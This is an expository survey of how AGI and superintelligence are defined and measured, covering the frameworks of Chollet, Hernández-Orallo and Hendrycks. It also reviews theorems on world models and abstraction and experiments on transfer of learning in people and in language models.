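The score also depends on when experience starts counting. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI with the breadth of human ability, as a system that learns as efficiently as people do. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels in ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. Astra learns at least as efficiently as people there if experience begins with the first move of a game, but if experience includes training,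 Astra has used far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Under Chollet's measure, this text must count as either experience or priors. People have priors too, since evolution gave them eyes and a readiness to see the world as made of objects.

Researchers disagree in a similar way about whether language models are already general. George Musser reports two of their views in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, 2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet, and would learn better than people from much less reading. Agüera y Arcas's argument concerns the numerator of Chollet's formula and Bach's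 concerns the denominator, so both could be right about the facts.

One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. The other had always thought of intelligence as a capacity rather than a process. A retired judge, for example, may be slow to learn new software but still see at once where a contract will fail. Chollet's measure would lower her score because she has had decades of practice.

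The same objection applies more strongly to superintelligence. A system that outdid everyone in every existing field after very inefficient training, but could learn nothing more, would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, at least until a new field appeared. It might not be especially intelligent by Chollet's. There is good reason to prefer Chollet's measure for predicting how the system will handle new problems, but not for assessing what it can do today.

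### Generality apart from capability

Musser also points out that a system's level of intelligence is separate from its generality. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but could barely write. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a similar split in "Levels of AGI", a 2023 framework by Morris and colleagues that grades depth of performance separately from breadth.

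Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, defined the distinction mathematically. They reject measuring generality by how evenly an agent scores on different tasks. In their example, two agents both average 0.625 over six tasks. The first looks more general because it gets something right on every task, while the second fails two of them completely. But those two tasks are the hardest. The second agent handles nearly everything easy, while the first makes mistakes at every level of difficulty because it cannot do one kind of problem.

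Their measure therefore starts with difficulty. Let *h* be the difficulty of a problem and ψ(*h*) the agent's average success on problems of that difficulty, between 0 and 1. Then:

- capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*
- moment: M = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*
- spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²)
- generality: Γ = 1/S

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. M also sums successes, but gives harder ones more weight. If two agents have the same capability, the one with the higher M succeeds on more hard problems, so it must fail on more easy ones. Its spread is therefore larger and its generality lower.

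For example, here are three agents with equal capability on a scale of difficulty from 0 to 10:

| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves half the problems at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Solves only problems harder than 5 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

An agent can be perfectly general but not very capable, like an assistant that can do any simple errand and nothing harder. Superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, must be both.

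Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to 48 people and 12 computer programs that had to complete series of letters. They based the difficulty of each series on the length and running time of the programs that could generate it. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet did very well, but they were less general than most of the people because they solved some difficult series that fitted their method and failed simple ones that did not. But in a comparison of people with simple trial-and-error learning programs, the two groups had similar capability and the programs were more general.

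Hernández-Orallo and colleagues mostly did not find that more capable people were more specialized, a pattern one might expect from Spearman's suggestion that general ability matters less among more able people. Capability and generality had almost no correlation (0.03) among 496 people who solved mazes and a positive correlation (0.36) among those who did the letter series. This is mild evidence against a built-in trade-off between capability and generality. But each test covered only one kind of problem, so the results don't show whether an agent that is excellent at mazes is also good at contract law.

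Extending the measure to many domains would require a common scale of difficulty, and the choice of scale can change the results even within one domain. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers by species. A kind of decision tree ranked as the most general program under one measure of difficulty, but a program using a different method ranked first under another.

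Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure of generality does not require transfer. An agent with a separate routine for every easy problem would count as perfectly general. They say the measure could apply to what an agent can learn, but their experiments cover only what agents can already do.

### AGI as a list of human abilities

One can define general intelligence using the list of mental abilities that psychologists have identified in people over more than a century of research. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by looking for patterns in people's results on many different tests. Each of ten broad abilities is worth 10 percent of an "AGI score", and a system counts as AGI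 when it reaches 100 percent.

Hendrycks and colleagues published these scores in October 2025, for models that OpenAI has since replaced:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
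| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, such as remembering the gist of a story or a user's corrections from one occasion to the next. Learning has a limited place in the definition, since a system that could never retain anything new might still score 90 percent. Adapting to new rules, which Chollet treats as nearly all of intelligence, is one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning.

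Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities separately because a system might pass a broader test by using a strength to make up for a weakness. This makes sense for measuring how closely a machine resembles a person, but less sense for superintelligence, where making up for a weakness may be all that matters. Their list of abilities includes keeping a musical beat. A machine that surpassed everyone in science, law and diplomacy but could not keep a beat would not be AGI by this definition, which most people would find odd.

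*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for stating exactly whom the machine has to match, but finds it ambiguous about whether a system must act independently. Hendrycks and colleagues do not include this among the abilities, or say whether performing well when prompted is enough. A system that answers every question perfectly but never starts anything itself might therefore qualify. Under the goal-reaching definitions, it would score lower in any environment where nobody tells it what to do.

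### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that the field should stop aiming at generality. They sort definitions of AGI on a grid, by whether a system can already do tasks or can learn to do them, and by the scope of those tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do. They classify Legg and Hutter's definition as doing anything at all, and Hendrycks and colleagues' as doing what people can do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which limits the scope to important human tasks.

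Goldfeder, Wyder and their co-authors, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which they define as intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" that can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human ability. They measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. They consider Chollet's definition the closest to theirs, but they reject the word "general" and his use of people as the benchmark.

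Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a definition should set a feasible goal, be consistent and allow people to measure progress. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no system with finite resources can do well in every computable environment. But Legg and Hutter proposed a scale rather than a required score, so an agent can be rated without reaching the top. The definition's position on the grid is also doubtful, because Legg and Hutter's agents start each environment with no history and have to learn while they earn rewards.

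The objection to definitions based on lists of tasks is more convincing. New kinds of work keep appearing, so nobody can finish testing whether a machine does all of them, but testers can measure how long the machine takes to learn a sample of new ones.

Learning speed also has a weakness as a measure of intelligence, because developers can increase it by building a vast store of knowledge into a system. Such a system will learn most new skills quickly, and Chollet included priors in his formula to correct for this. Goldfeder and colleagues also don't specify which tasks are useful, and the breadth of their definition depends on that.

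Bostrom's definition requires a system to be better than people, while Goldfeder and colleagues' requires it to be able to become better. The difference is small if the system can master a field in an afternoon, but large if it needs ten years. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best systems to combine specialised parts, because they think finite resources favour specialists. They also suggest that an internal model of the world would help a system use what it knows on new tasks. These are views about how to build an adaptable system, and a system that learned every task separately but very fast would still meet their definition.

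### Whether human intelligence is general

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general" because they think it does not describe even people. They argue that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and that people do not notice other skills because they lack them. Some animals find their way by echoes far better than people can. Goldfeder and colleagues use the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history. Programs that play much better than he does are not hard to write, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

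Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly disagreed with LeCun in December 2025, and Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two accuse LeCun's side of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense. They hold that a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that brains "are in fact extremely general". Goldfeder and colleagues reply that it is far from obvious that brains can do this even in principle. Real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can deal with only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

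Neither argument settles much. Being able to carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, is not a high standard, since a cheap computer with unlimited storage could do the same once somebody supplied the program. And every finite system can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, so this limit doesn't distinguish a person from a calculator or a superintelligence.

The chess example is stronger, but it is evidence about capability rather than generality. In Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' terms, Carlsen's curve of success falls to zero at a lower difficulty than a chess engine's, but that does not make his success less even across domains. Evolution did not prepare anyone for chess, so the fact that people can learn it at all is some evidence for Hassabis's view. Echolocation is a better example of narrowness because it is a whole kind of task that people do badly.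 People may be very general over the problems that interest them without being at all general over the problems that could exist. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only generality over the problems that interest people.

### Five cases compared

The table applies six definitions to the same five cases. Most entries are judgements, because nobody has calculated the scores. One case is a lookup table that holds a good response to every situation it will meet.

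| Definition | Chess engine | Natural selection | Very large lookup table | Current language model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient cross-domain optimisation (Yudkowsky) | Low: one domain | Low: many domains, but very wasteful | Depends on whether the work of filling it counts | Broad, but efficiency is hard to compare | High |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Very low | Low: loses reward during trial and error | Close to the maximum | Unknown | Unknown, perhaps modest |
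| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | Low: cannot learn other tasks | Low: needs billions of years of trials | Low: every answer is built in | High or low, depending on how training counts | High |
| Generality | Low: fails easy problems outside chess | Unclear: no agreed scale of difficulty | High if it covers everything up to some difficulty | Broad but uneven | High on everyday problems |
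| AGI score | Close to 0% | Cannot take the tests | Up to 100% | 57% for GPT-5 in 2025 | 100% for a well-educated adult |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | No: cannot learn other tasks | No: far too slow | No: has skills but acquires none | Not shown for all human tasks | No: cannot learn to beat the best people at everything |

Only Chollet's definition itself requires transfer, and only if each unfamiliar problem counts as a new domain. The AGI score nearly does the same for abstraction, because its list of abilities includes induction, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as discovering the rules behind how something behaves. A system that could not do this would score below 100 percent. Under the other four definitions, a system could in principle score high without abstraction or transfer, so whether any real system could do so is an empirical question.

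## What has been proved about general agents, abstraction and models of the world

Mathematical theorems can help answer whether a real system could be highly intelligent without abstraction or transfer between domains. Some show limits on what any learning method can do, and others show what an agent must know about its surroundings if it succeeds at enough goals. These theorems support the need for abstraction more than the need for transfer.

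### The no-free-lunch theorems

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search methods perform equally well on average over every possible problem. In their setting, a problem gives a value to each point in a finite set. A search method checks new points one at a time, choosing each based on the values already seen, and the goal is to find a high value quickly. Averaged over all possible problems, going uphill does no better than going downhill or picking points at random.

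Suppose three boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, so there are eight possible arrangements. If a searcher opens the first box and finds a 1, four arrangements remain, and the second box contains a 1 in two of them. Opening the first box therefore gives the searcher no information about the second, and no strategy for choosing the next box is better than any other.

The same holds for prediction. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) show in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that if all possible ways of labelling the cases are equally likely, any program that sorts things into two classes gets half of the unseen cases wrong on average, whatever it learned from the examples. If all possible histories of the sky's colour were equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies would be no reason to expect blue rather than green tomorrow.

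The theorems show that no method excels in every possible world. People often cite them for the stronger conclusion that each domain needs its own specially designed method, which would favour a collection of specialists over a general learner. Wolpert and Macready partly support this conclusion. They warn that structure in a problem justifies choosing a particular method only if the user knows that structure and builds it into the method. In a later paper, they again stress the need to exploit knowledge of the specific problem.

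### Why a world with regularities is different

Almost all possible problems have no pattern. At most about one in 500,000 binary strings has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. An average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely over noise, which nobody can learn to predict.

Real data are very different from random data. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained neural networks to compress the labels in collections of images and tables, and compressed most of them far more than random labels can be compressed. They also took a type of network designed for images and gave it tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, arranged as if each entry were a pixel. The network still generalised to new cases.

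Only the network's design carried over to each new subject, not anything it had learned, so this is not transfer. It resembles the learner who picks up the spear and the sword equally easily, though learning one doesn't help with the other. Goldblum and colleagues think the design works so widely because it favours simple patterns, which real problems in many domains have.

A preference for simplicity also partly addresses Wolpert and Macready's warning. It is still an assumption about the world, but this one assumption can cover every domain that has regularities. Lattimore and Hutter prove that some method beats chance if simpler problems are more likely, though they call this result "extremely weak". They get better results from a method that picks the simplest rule consistent with its examples, if the examples are varied enough.

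In one of their cases, a learner that prefers simple rules must learn that the label of a four-digit binary string is its first digit. If its examples are the eight strings that begin with 0, it will choose the rule "always 0" and mislabel all eight strings that begin with 1. If the examples are picked by coin toss, it will probably find the right rule. A learner that prefers simple rules therefore still needs broad experience.

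### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for simplicity into a complete method of prediction. Given a string of binary digits *x*, Solomonoff induction predicts the next digit in four steps:

1. Consider every program that could run on a chosen reference machine.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−length), as Legg and Hutter do with environments.
3. Discard the programs whose output does not begin with *x*.
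4. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that give 0 next and of those that give 1, and predict each digit in proportion to its total.

The total weight of the programs that fit the data is:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits. Suppose only two programs fit the data so far. One is 10 bits long and outputs 0 next, and the other is 20 bits long and outputs 1. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, so the method gives 0 a probability of about 99.9%. If the next digit is 1, the method discards the short program and predicts with the long one.

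Hutter's AIXI extends this from prediction to action. Its programs describe environments, taking the agent's actions as input and giving observations and rewards as output. At each step, AIXI discards the programs that do not fit its history. It then calculates how much reward each possible plan would bring under each remaining program, averages these amounts using the programs' weights, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest average.

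AIXI has no separate mechanism for transfer, but its preference for short programs can have the same effect. Suppose the shortest description of what AIXI has seen of chess takes 500 bits, the shortest description of what it has seen of law takes 600, and the two have 200 bits in common. Describing them separately takes 1,100 bits, while a program that uses the common part twice takes about 900. The shorter program gets 2²⁰⁰ times as much weight, so an AIXI that already knows chess needs to find only 400 more bits to learn law. If the two domains had nothing in common, AIXI would learn law from scratch.

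AIXI relies on abstraction, because a short program that reproduces a long history must capture what many of the observations have in common. This idealized agent therefore shows that an agent can be general without a special mechanism for transferring ideas between domains, but it doesn't show that an agent can be general without abstraction.

Nobody can build AIXI or run Solomonoff induction exactly, because M(x) is not computable. Calculating it would require knowing which programs will eventually produce the right output and which will run forever without producing it, and no program can determine this in every case. A real learner can try only a small fraction of the possible programs, so it may gain a great deal from first trying ideas that have worked in other domains. Transfer could therefore matter much more to real systems than to these ideal ones.

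### Lookup tables and the number of cases

Ned Block's hypothetical table of conversational replies (1981) shows that intelligent behaviour without abstraction is logically possible. The usual objection is that the table would need too many entries to be built.

Even a small task, such as adding any two numbers of up to 20 digits, needs an enormous lookup table. There are about 10²⁰ such numbers, so the table needs about 10⁴⁰ entries. A machine that wrote a billion entries a second would take more than 20 trillion times the age of the universe to fill it.

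The addition rule that children learn at school can be written in a few lines. They work from the right-hand column to the left, adding the two digits and any carry, writing down the last digit of the result and carrying the rest. The rule still needs a table of the 100 sums of two single digits, but it uses the same table in every column. It is an abstraction because it ignores everything about the numbers except the two digits in the column and the carry. Going from 20-digit to 21-digit numbers makes a full table of sums 100 times larger but leaves the rule unchanged.

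A table can't be limited to the sums that people will actually ask for, because nobody knows in advance which ones those will be. A table with 10³⁰ entries, far more than all the world's computers could store, would contain the answer to only one random question in ten billion.

This argument also depends on regularity. If the answers to sums had no pattern, no rule would be much shorter than the table of answers, and nobody could do arithmetic. A machine with unlimited storage could look up every answer without abstraction. But physical machines have limited storage, so when there is a pattern and there are more cases than a machine can store, it must use some kind of abstraction to handle them reliably.

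However, the argument applies only within each domain. A system could use one set of rules for addition and an unrelated set for drafting contracts, since knowing how to carry digits doesn't help with contracts. The rules also don't have to be the ones a scientist would choose, since some trained models predict well without learning the underlying law.

### Agents that cope with change

Researchers have also studied what a successful agent must know about its surroundings. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", which a controller can satisfy by always doing the same thing, without any information about the system it controls. The theorem therefore proves much less than the claim people often take from it, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

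*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent makes nearly the best possible decisions after every change in a large class of changes to its environment, an approximate causal model of that environment can be reconstructed from its decisions. The agent bases each decision on some information, but its success also depends on facts it may not be able to see. It is told what has changed and has to decide well without further training, like a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment.

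A causal model describes what affects what, not just which things occur together. Infections and fevers often occur together, but you cannot tell from this whether lowering a fever would cure the infection. An agent that makes good decisions both when someone lowers the fever and when someone cures the infection must have information about what affects what in some form.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a doctor should treat a patient only if the chance of disease is above 20 percent, and an observer wants to know how common the disease was on a ward originally. The observer asks what the doctor would do if a drug had already cured a random tenth of the cases, then two tenths, and so on. If the doctor stops treating patients once the drug has cured 60 percent of cases, the original chance of disease must have been 50 percent, because the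 remaining 40 percent of 50 percent is 20 percent. Richens and Everitt use many such questions to recover the whole model, including how the hidden facts affect one another.

The recovered model is exact in almost all environments if the agent's decisions are perfect. When decisions are slightly worse than perfect, the model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt conclude that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'". By "understanding" they mean a causal model, which is close to how this report uses the word.

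Their assumptions are strong. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant feature of the environment, and its decisions must not affect that environment. The second assumption fits a doctor's diagnosis better than an operation, which changes the patient. A follow-up paper, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), extends the result to agents whose decisions do affect the environment.

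Richens and Everitt also use "domain" more narrowly than this report does. For them, an agent enters a new domain when the same environment changes in some way, as when the doctor moves to another ward. Their theorem therefore covers fairly near transfer, but not a doctor who takes up law.

### Agents that pursue many goals

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour could emerge from continual interaction with the world, without any internal representation of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues set out to prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that agents need such a representation to achieve many different goals over many steps.

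The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which state it is in. It can eventually get from any state to any other, and the probabilities that govern what happens do not change over time. A goal is a series of sub-goals, or a choice between such series, and its depth *n* is the largest number of sub-goals in a series. The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to a certain depth, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

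A world model here means the probability of moving to each possible next state after each action in each state. Richens and colleagues extract these probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose that a lever opens a door 30 percent of the time. The agent has to pull the lever ten times, and it succeeds if it correctly commits itself to one of two outcomes:

- The door opens at most *r* times.
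- The door opens more than *r* times.

If *r* is 2, a good agent chooses "more than 2", which has a 62 percent chance. If *r* is 3, it chooses "at most 3", which has a 65 percent chance. Anyone who watches the agent switch can infer that the door opens about three times in ten, even if the agent has no way to report this. Repeating the procedure for every state and action gives the whole model.

If *P* is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most:

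√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example:

| True probability | Depth of goals | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 10,001 | 0.1 | 0.0075 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.015 |

An agent that fails less or can achieve longer goals must have a more accurate model. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. In the last row, the possible error is larger than the probability itself, so an agent can meet the standard and still know almost nothing about rare events.

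Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. The recovered models were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. For example, to open a door at once, an agent needs to know which of two levers is more likely to work, but not whether the chances are 60 and 30 percent or 90 and 10. Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of such a short-sighted agent, even an optimal one, reveals nothing definite about the probabilities. This exception probably matters little for superintelligence, because science, law and business involve goals that take many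 steps.

### How far these theorems reach

The theorem about goals concerns what one can work out from an agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues state that it does not show that the agent uses its model to plan. A huge table with a good response to every goal in every situation would also contain a world model in this sense. The model can be a plain list of probabilities, 2,000 of them for 20 states and 5 actions, and the agent need not notice what any of them have in common.

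The theorem and the counting argument together show why a general agent would need abstraction. A world described by 300 yes-or-no facts has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No agent could store a separate list of probabilities for each state, so an agent that achieved long goals throughout such a world would need a compressed model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly describes practical world models as capturing only selected properties of the world, at whatever level of abstraction is useful for the purpose.

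Even so, one abstraction need not serve every domain. An agent that is competent over a range of goals must have a model of whatever those goals depend on, but the model can be in separate pieces. For example, an environment could consist of a chess club and a law office joined by a corridor. An agent that achieves goals that take many steps in both places must model both, but its two compressed models could share nothing except the corridor, and the theorem would still hold.

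*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes this dependence on the goals explicit and extends the results to agents that act partly at random, see only part of their environment, and do well on average rather than on every goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also covers random behaviour and hidden facts. When agents only do well on average, longer goals no longer guarantee an arbitrarily accurate model, because Nayebi's bound includes an error from the agent's failures that does not shrink as the goals get longer.

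When an agent cannot see everything, it also needs memory. Two patients may have the same rash today, but only one may have reacted badly to penicillin last year. If they need different treatments, a doctor who remembers neither patient's history will treat at least one wrongly. Nayebi proves that an agent with a low enough failure rate cannot merge histories in its memory when they call for opposite decisions, if the tests include enough such cases. Theorems of this kind cannot show that an agent makes distinctions that its goals never test.

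Nayebi then divides the tests into blocks, which could stand for domains. Suppose that an agent falls 0.1 percent short of the best possible performance on average, and that a decision counts as clear if one answer is at least 75 percent likely to be right. If law makes up half of the tests, the agent has at most a 0.6 percent chance of confusing legal cases that call for opposite clear decisions. If law makes up only 1 percent of the tests, the limit rises to 30 percent. An agent can therefore have an excellent average and still understand a rarely tested domain badly. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence mostly rules this out, since it requires high performance in virtually every domain.

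The result about blocks, which Nayebi calls "informational modularity", requires the agent to keep the distinctions that matter in each domain. One shared representation could do this as well as several separate ones, so the theorem does not show that the agent must have separate modules. It is compatible with both a single general mind and a collection of specialists.

One of Nayebi's results comes closer to abstraction. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither remembers more than the tests require, they must draw the same distinctions in memory. Such agents remember only what matters to their decisions, which is very nearly the definition of an abstraction. But Nayebi assumes that the agents remember no more than they need, and does not prove that success requires this.

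### A proposed list of requirements

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) claims much more than these theorems establish. Bakshi, who works at an Indian law firm, draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to list 23 properties that any general intelligence must have. They include causal reasoning, a body, emotions, participation in a culture that builds up knowledge over generations, and a connection between symbols and the things they stand for. Bakshi argues that none reduces to another, and that no single advance in AI design can therefore produce artificial general intelligence.

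Bakshi defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. Bakshi counts a property as necessary only if a system without it would fail in some significant class of domains. This is a sensible test, but Bakshi applies it through arguments rather than proofs, and examines only six of the properties in depth. The arguments also rely heavily on humans, the only example of general intelligence Bakshi recognises. Bakshi concedes this, and says there is a weaker case that a body and social intelligence are necessary than that causal reasoning is.

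Some of the arguments concern legal status rather than ability. Bakshi says a system whose symbols have no connection to the physical world cannot be a witness or a party to a contract. That may be true, but a system could give excellent legal advice without being allowed to testify.

It is also doubtful that irreducible properties require separate advances. Bakshi takes the idea of irreducibility from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that one cannot translate the concepts of psychology or economics into those of physics. But one change can improve several things even if nobody can define any of them in terms of the others. For example, a good night's sleep improves a person's memory, mood and reaction time. Bakshi claims that advances in language models have not produced advances in robot control, yet also describes robots that get much of their ability to interpret words such as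 "cup" from models trained on text and images from the internet.

One of Bakshi's testable predictions is that progress in connecting symbols to the world will not carry over to causal reasoning. Bakshi would abandon it if scores on the two abilities correlated above 0.7 across at least ten families of leading AI models within a year. That is a high threshold, since even the correlation Spearman found between French and English marks was below it. Bakshi's evidence from tests of unfamiliar problems stops in 2025, before GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC Prize's games.

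Causal reasoning has the best mathematical support of anything on the list, because Richens and Everitt proved that agents need a causal model to cope with a wide enough range of changes. Their result covers questions about what would happen if someone intervened. Bakshi also requires answering questions about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, as courts do when deciding whether a defendant caused an injury. Nayebi proved that even perfect performance on the goals used to extract a world model does not, in general, determine the answers to these questions.

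## Experiments on whether learning carries over between domains, in people and in AI models

None of these theorems requires a general agent to use in one domain what it learned in another. Experiments can show how much existing agents do this. For more than a century, psychologists have trained people on one task and tested them on others, and have mostly found that little carries over when the tasks are very different. Researchers now run similar experiments on AI models, with more varied results.

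### Transfer in people

Around 1900, schools often defended Latin and geometry as exercise for the mind in general. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this idea in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions* (1901). People practised estimating the areas of rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres until they were much better at it. They improved only 44 percent as much at judging other shapes of the same size, and 30 percent as much at judging larger rectangles. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only as far as the two share particular elements.

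Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied a more distant kind of transfer in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980). They gave students a problem about a patient with a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they combine only at the tumour. About 10 percent of students found this solution without help.

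Other students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will explode under a large force, so the general sends small groups along different roads to arrive together. About 30 percent of these students solved the tumour problem, and about 75 percent did so once the experimenters hinted that the story might help. So most of them could use the story, but fewer than half of those students noticed without a hint that it was relevant.

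In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak had students write down what two such stories had in common. This roughly doubled the share who solved the tumour problem without a hint. About nine in ten students who clearly described the idea of small converging forces solved the problem, compared with about three in ten whose descriptions missed it. This is some of the best evidence that far transfer in people works through abstraction, but it is not conclusive, since cleverer students may be better at both describing stories and solving problems.

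Longer training has had disappointing results. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies of chess lessons for schoolchildren in *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (2016). On average, the lessons raised scores on other tests by 0.34 standard deviations, enough to lift an average child above 63 percent of the others. But very few of these studies gave the comparison group a new activity, so the gain may have come from novelty and extra attention.

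*Cognitive and Academic Benefits of Music Training with Children* (2020) covered 54 studies of music lessons, with almost 7,000 children. The average gain in cognitive and academic skills was 0.18 standard deviations, but it fell to about zero in studies that assigned children at random and gave the comparison group a different activity. *Working Memory Training in Typically Developing Children* (2017) found that exercises in holding information in mind improved performance on similar memory tasks by 0.46 standard deviations, but improved performance on less related tasks, such as mathematics, by only 0.12.

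### Whether apparent transfer is really general ability

Spearman's correlations between school subjects could reflect transfer, but they could also reflect general ability. In most large sets of mental tests, one common factor, known as *g*, accounts for about 40 percent of the differences among people. If good chess players learn contract law faster than other people do, chess may have taught them something useful, or people with high general ability may be more likely to get good at chess.

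In *Mental Discipline in High School Studies* (1924), Thorndike tried to separate these explanations by testing more than 8,000 pupils at the start and end of a school year. Pupils who took Latin or geometry improved hardly more than those who took practical subjects. Pupils who began with higher scores improved more, whatever they studied. Thorndike concluded that Latin seemed to produce good thinkers mainly because pupils who already thought well tended to take it.

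People are broadly capable even though training in one field does little for their performance in a distant one. This suggests that people may have a learning procedure good enough to master each domain more or less from scratch. It counts against the idea that their breadth comes mainly from specialised skills carried from field to field.

However, these experiments can't measure everything that people carry over. A law student who has never seen a contract can already read, count and guess what other people want, and no experimenter can remove those abilities to see how the student would do without them. Broad training over many years also seems to have some general effect. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ scores by 1 to 5 points.

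It is also unclear how well the human results apply to a superintelligence. Gick and Holyoak's students mostly failed to notice that a story was relevant. A machine that could compare each new problem with everything it had ever read might not have this difficulty, and might gain much more from the same abstraction.

### Mathematical training in language models

With AI models, experimenters can train identical copies differently, so initial differences in general ability cannot explain the results. But a language model has already been trained on text from a large part of the internet. If further training in mathematics improves its answers about medicine, that training may have taught it something new or made it better at using what it had already learned.

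In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on mathematics alone. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, a method usually called supervised fine-tuning. Another learned by reinforcement learning, writing its own solutions and getting a reward when the final answer was right. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

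| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The other reasoning tests covered science, programming, planning and medicine. The last column covers simpler tasks, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation. Both kinds of training improved mathematics by a similar amount, but imitation made performance on the simpler tasks much worse. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference among more than 20 models trained by other developers.

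Much of the apparent transfer comes from one test, planning, on which the original model scored 10.7 and the two trained copies scored more than 65. Without that test, the average for other reasoning rises from 36.6 to 46.2 with reinforcement learning and to only 37.5 with imitation. The original model was probably better at planning than its score suggests. Models not trained to answer questions often fail to give answers in the format a test requires, and any training that fixes this will look like transfer.

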